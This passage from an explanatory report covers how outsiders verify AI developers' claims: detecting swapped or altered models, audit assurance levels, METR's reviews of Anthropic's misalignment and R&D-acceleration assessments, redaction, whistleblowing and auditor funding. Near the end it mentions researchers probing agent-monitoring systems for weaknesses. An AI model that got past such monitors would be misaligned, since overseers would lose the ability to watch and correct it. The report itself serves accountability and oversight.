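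This method needs only reference answers, not the model's weights, its probabilities or help from the company serving it. For a closed model, an auditor can save reference answers during the original evaluation. A real difference in later answers doesn't prove that the model was swapped, because the developer may instead have changed the hidden instructions that accompany each question, added a filter or reduced the precision of the arithmetic to save money. Whether any of these changes breaks a promise depends on what the developer said it would serve.

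For agents, which use tools such as search engines and file systems, the auditor can do a simpler count of how often they use each tool. *AgentProv* (2026) compares these frequencies between two services in the same situations. If the tested model searches the web in 70% of 200 trials and the public service does so in 50% of another 200, the gap is more than four standard errors.

Recomputation is more sensitive but needs more access. A model calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a seed. An auditor who has the weights and the seed can repeat the choice. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, the software might pick "Paris" whenever the random number is below 0.70. If the number is 0.45, a rounding error that changes 70% to 70.1% doesn't affect the choice. Ordinary hardware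 noise changes the choice only when the number is very close to the boundary, while using a different model changes it much more often.

*DiFR* (2025) measures these disagreements and works even when the auditor uses a different kind of chip. It distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999, using at most 300 tokens of output. A subtler change than this compression could take more text to detect. *DiFR* also describes a rank-based test that needs the reference model's probabilities but no seed. It uses one answer per prompt from the public service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model.

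For a closed model, a trusted third party or an isolated facility would have to hold the weights and repeat the calculation. The developer would also have to commit to its random seeds in advance, so that it could not search afterwards for a seed that happened to fit. If it committed to seeds for all its traffic, auditors could check answers that customers had already received. The developer would then gain nothing by recognising an auditor's account and sending the auditor's questions to the model that passed the test.

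## What do auditors with inside access find that company reports leave out?

Testing a product can show that a model behaves differently from what its developer promised, but it takes an audit to find out which models the developer kept to itself, what employees knew, or whether managers followed their own safety rules. In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside party with secure access to confidential material checks the developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against the relevant standards.

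Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot refuses to help with hacking. The developer's engineers may be using a version that doesn't refuse, on the same network that stores the company's model weights. The test result would be accurate, but the company would still be vulnerable. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one component and treats the result as a finding about the whole organisation.

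### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much of it depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies | Mainly one system | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is honest | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
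| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More confidential material, and risks across the company | Whether the company's wider practices match its claims | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little | The same full range | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

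To verify a claim about training compute, an auditor near the bottom of the scale might check the arithmetic in the developer's calculation. With more access, the auditor could read the logs of how the company allocated its chips and interview the engineers who ran the job. But a determined developer could falsify the logs and coach the engineers. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence the developer could not have forged, such as recordings of network traffic from equipment that both sides had inspected. Much of that equipment is still being designed, which helps explain why the upper levels are out of reach.

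A clean audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 means that the auditor found the company's claims consistent with what it showed them. An audit at these levels can still uncover a lie if the liar was careless or an employee reveals it.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with the reasons

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news about themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises Anthropic's second published assessment of the dangers its models pose, covering February to July. In that assessment, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier.

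Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

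A risk rating that is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm lapses when a stronger model arrives, while one that is low because of safeguards may still hold. The review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and the company had finished training newer ones by the time the review came out.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not tell whether anything was missing from the internal version too.

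Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments and did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed. Readers would need to know how many reviews were done, just as readers of a leaderboard that shows only the best of 27 scores would need to know that there were 27.

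### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A separate METR team, with far more access, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from 12 August to 29 October. This matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. According to METR's description, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive.

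METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of general capability had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up.

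Outsiders could not see some of this evidence. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. An auditor who plotted only released models could more easily have missed the change.

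Inside access also produces evidence that should be heavily discounted. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be an exaggeration, but even if it is accurate, research could be going only about twice as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the staff 12 times as fast cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54% of the original. The project then goes about 1.85 times as fast.

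In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

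By that indicator the public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell from the statement whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company thought it might be wrong. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. It did not accuse Anthropic of fraud, and its own interval is too wide to show that the true figure in August was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high also partly supports its wording. No test of a released model could have revealed the omission.

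The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

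Auditors can find simpler faults too. METR (2026) had reviewed the same chapter of Anthropic's February report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the chapter's conclusion. One of the problems was a miscounted survey response. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which let readers see what had changed after it talked with Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

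### What redaction takes away

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions more fully in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

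The explanation is plausible, because a precise account of what speeds up research would help anyone doing that research. But the redactions also removed the evidence that outsiders, such as economists or rival engineers, would need to dispute METR's conclusions. METR concedes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. For example, METR might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

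METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Without such a statement, a reader can't distinguish a report that lost a few trade secrets from one that lost its main argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to its risk report were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The importance of redactions also varies with the subject. Evidence about how fast a company improves its models is more useful to competitors than evidence about most safety failures, so it is probably harder to publish.

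A redacted report can still be checked if someone other than the public receives the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An easier precaution would be for the auditor to publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that anyone who later obtained a copy could confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

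### What employees can see

Power meters and network recordings can show that chips did undeclared work. An employee may know who ordered it and why the company didn't declare it. Employees also know things that leave no physical trace, for example that a "failed experiment" in the compute records was part of the real training run, or that the team tried 30 versions of a model before choosing one to test.

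The chance that somebody reports a secret depends on how many people share it, by the same formula as the chance of finding a false record in a random sample. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, while one shared by 20 has an 18% chance. The formula probably overstates the chance for large groups, because colleagues don't act independently. They may hold shares in the same company, have signed the same confidentiality agreements and have heard the same explanation of why the conduct was acceptable.

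SB 53 protects some of these people. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

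SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps that matter for detecting misreporting. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices a hidden collection of pirated books is unlikely to qualify, and the books would not pose a catastrophic risk anyway. California's general whistleblower law may help someone who reports another legal violation to the government, but an inflated benchmark score may not break any law. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside auditors.

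The EU AI Office's channel accepts anonymous reports, in any EU language, from people with a professional connection to a model's developer. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. That probably offers little reassurance to someone working in San Francisco, whose employer could dismiss them under American employment law. But even a tip that proves nothing can be useful, because the AI Office can learn from it which document to demand, and the developer then risks a fine if it answers misleadingly.

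David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and published an essay arguing that OpenAI and its competitors were not nearly careful enough, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Robinson criticises the industry's culture but does not identify a false figure or a broken rule. An auditor could use such a warning to decide where to look, but a regulator could not fine anyone based on it. Insiders can also be mistaken or motivated by a grievance, so their reports need the same checking as the company's own statements.

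### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

An auditor invited in by a company depends on that company for access, even if it takes no money. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. AI companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. This funding makes METR less dependent on any one developer, but donors can lose interest, and auditing every leading company continuously would require much more than one well-funded nonprofit.

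Most auditors in other industries get their fees from the companies they examine. Suppose an AI auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a client, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Writing that report would cost the auditor $3 million in fees on average. If developers instead paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors, the findings would not affect the auditor's income from that client. Somebody would have to run the fund, though, and a developer could no longer turn away an auditor it did not trust with its secrets.

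Brundage and colleagues want the AI industry to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing firms. Many of the few people who understand how frontier models are trained have worked for the companies that train them, so waiting periods would temporarily rule them out as auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to check the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

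For now, the companies set most of the terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what they could publish. Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

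Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons on those terms. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent, so they can't hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

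Even METR's embedded staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Without the architecture, they may not know how many weights a model uses per token, which they would need to recalculate its training compute from its size and training data. In that case, they would have to rely on chip records.

Auditors with inside access also have limited time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Checking a random sample of records would help them cover more in the time they have, but it could miss the evidence on many important questions, such as whether managers ignored a warning, because that evidence is not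 spread evenly across a company's files.

Auditors can also test safeguards directly. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In work published in October, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These tests need few people, but the company must trust them a great deal because they learn how to get past its defences.

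That trust has to extend to the auditor's own security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that holds secrets from several competing developers is a more attractive target than if it held only one of those secrets.

Technical tools could reduce the material an auditor has to hold. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined on audits that do not require the developer to hand over its model or the auditor to hand over its private tests. Confidential computing is one way to run such an audit, but both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and current versions are generally impractical for running the largest models.
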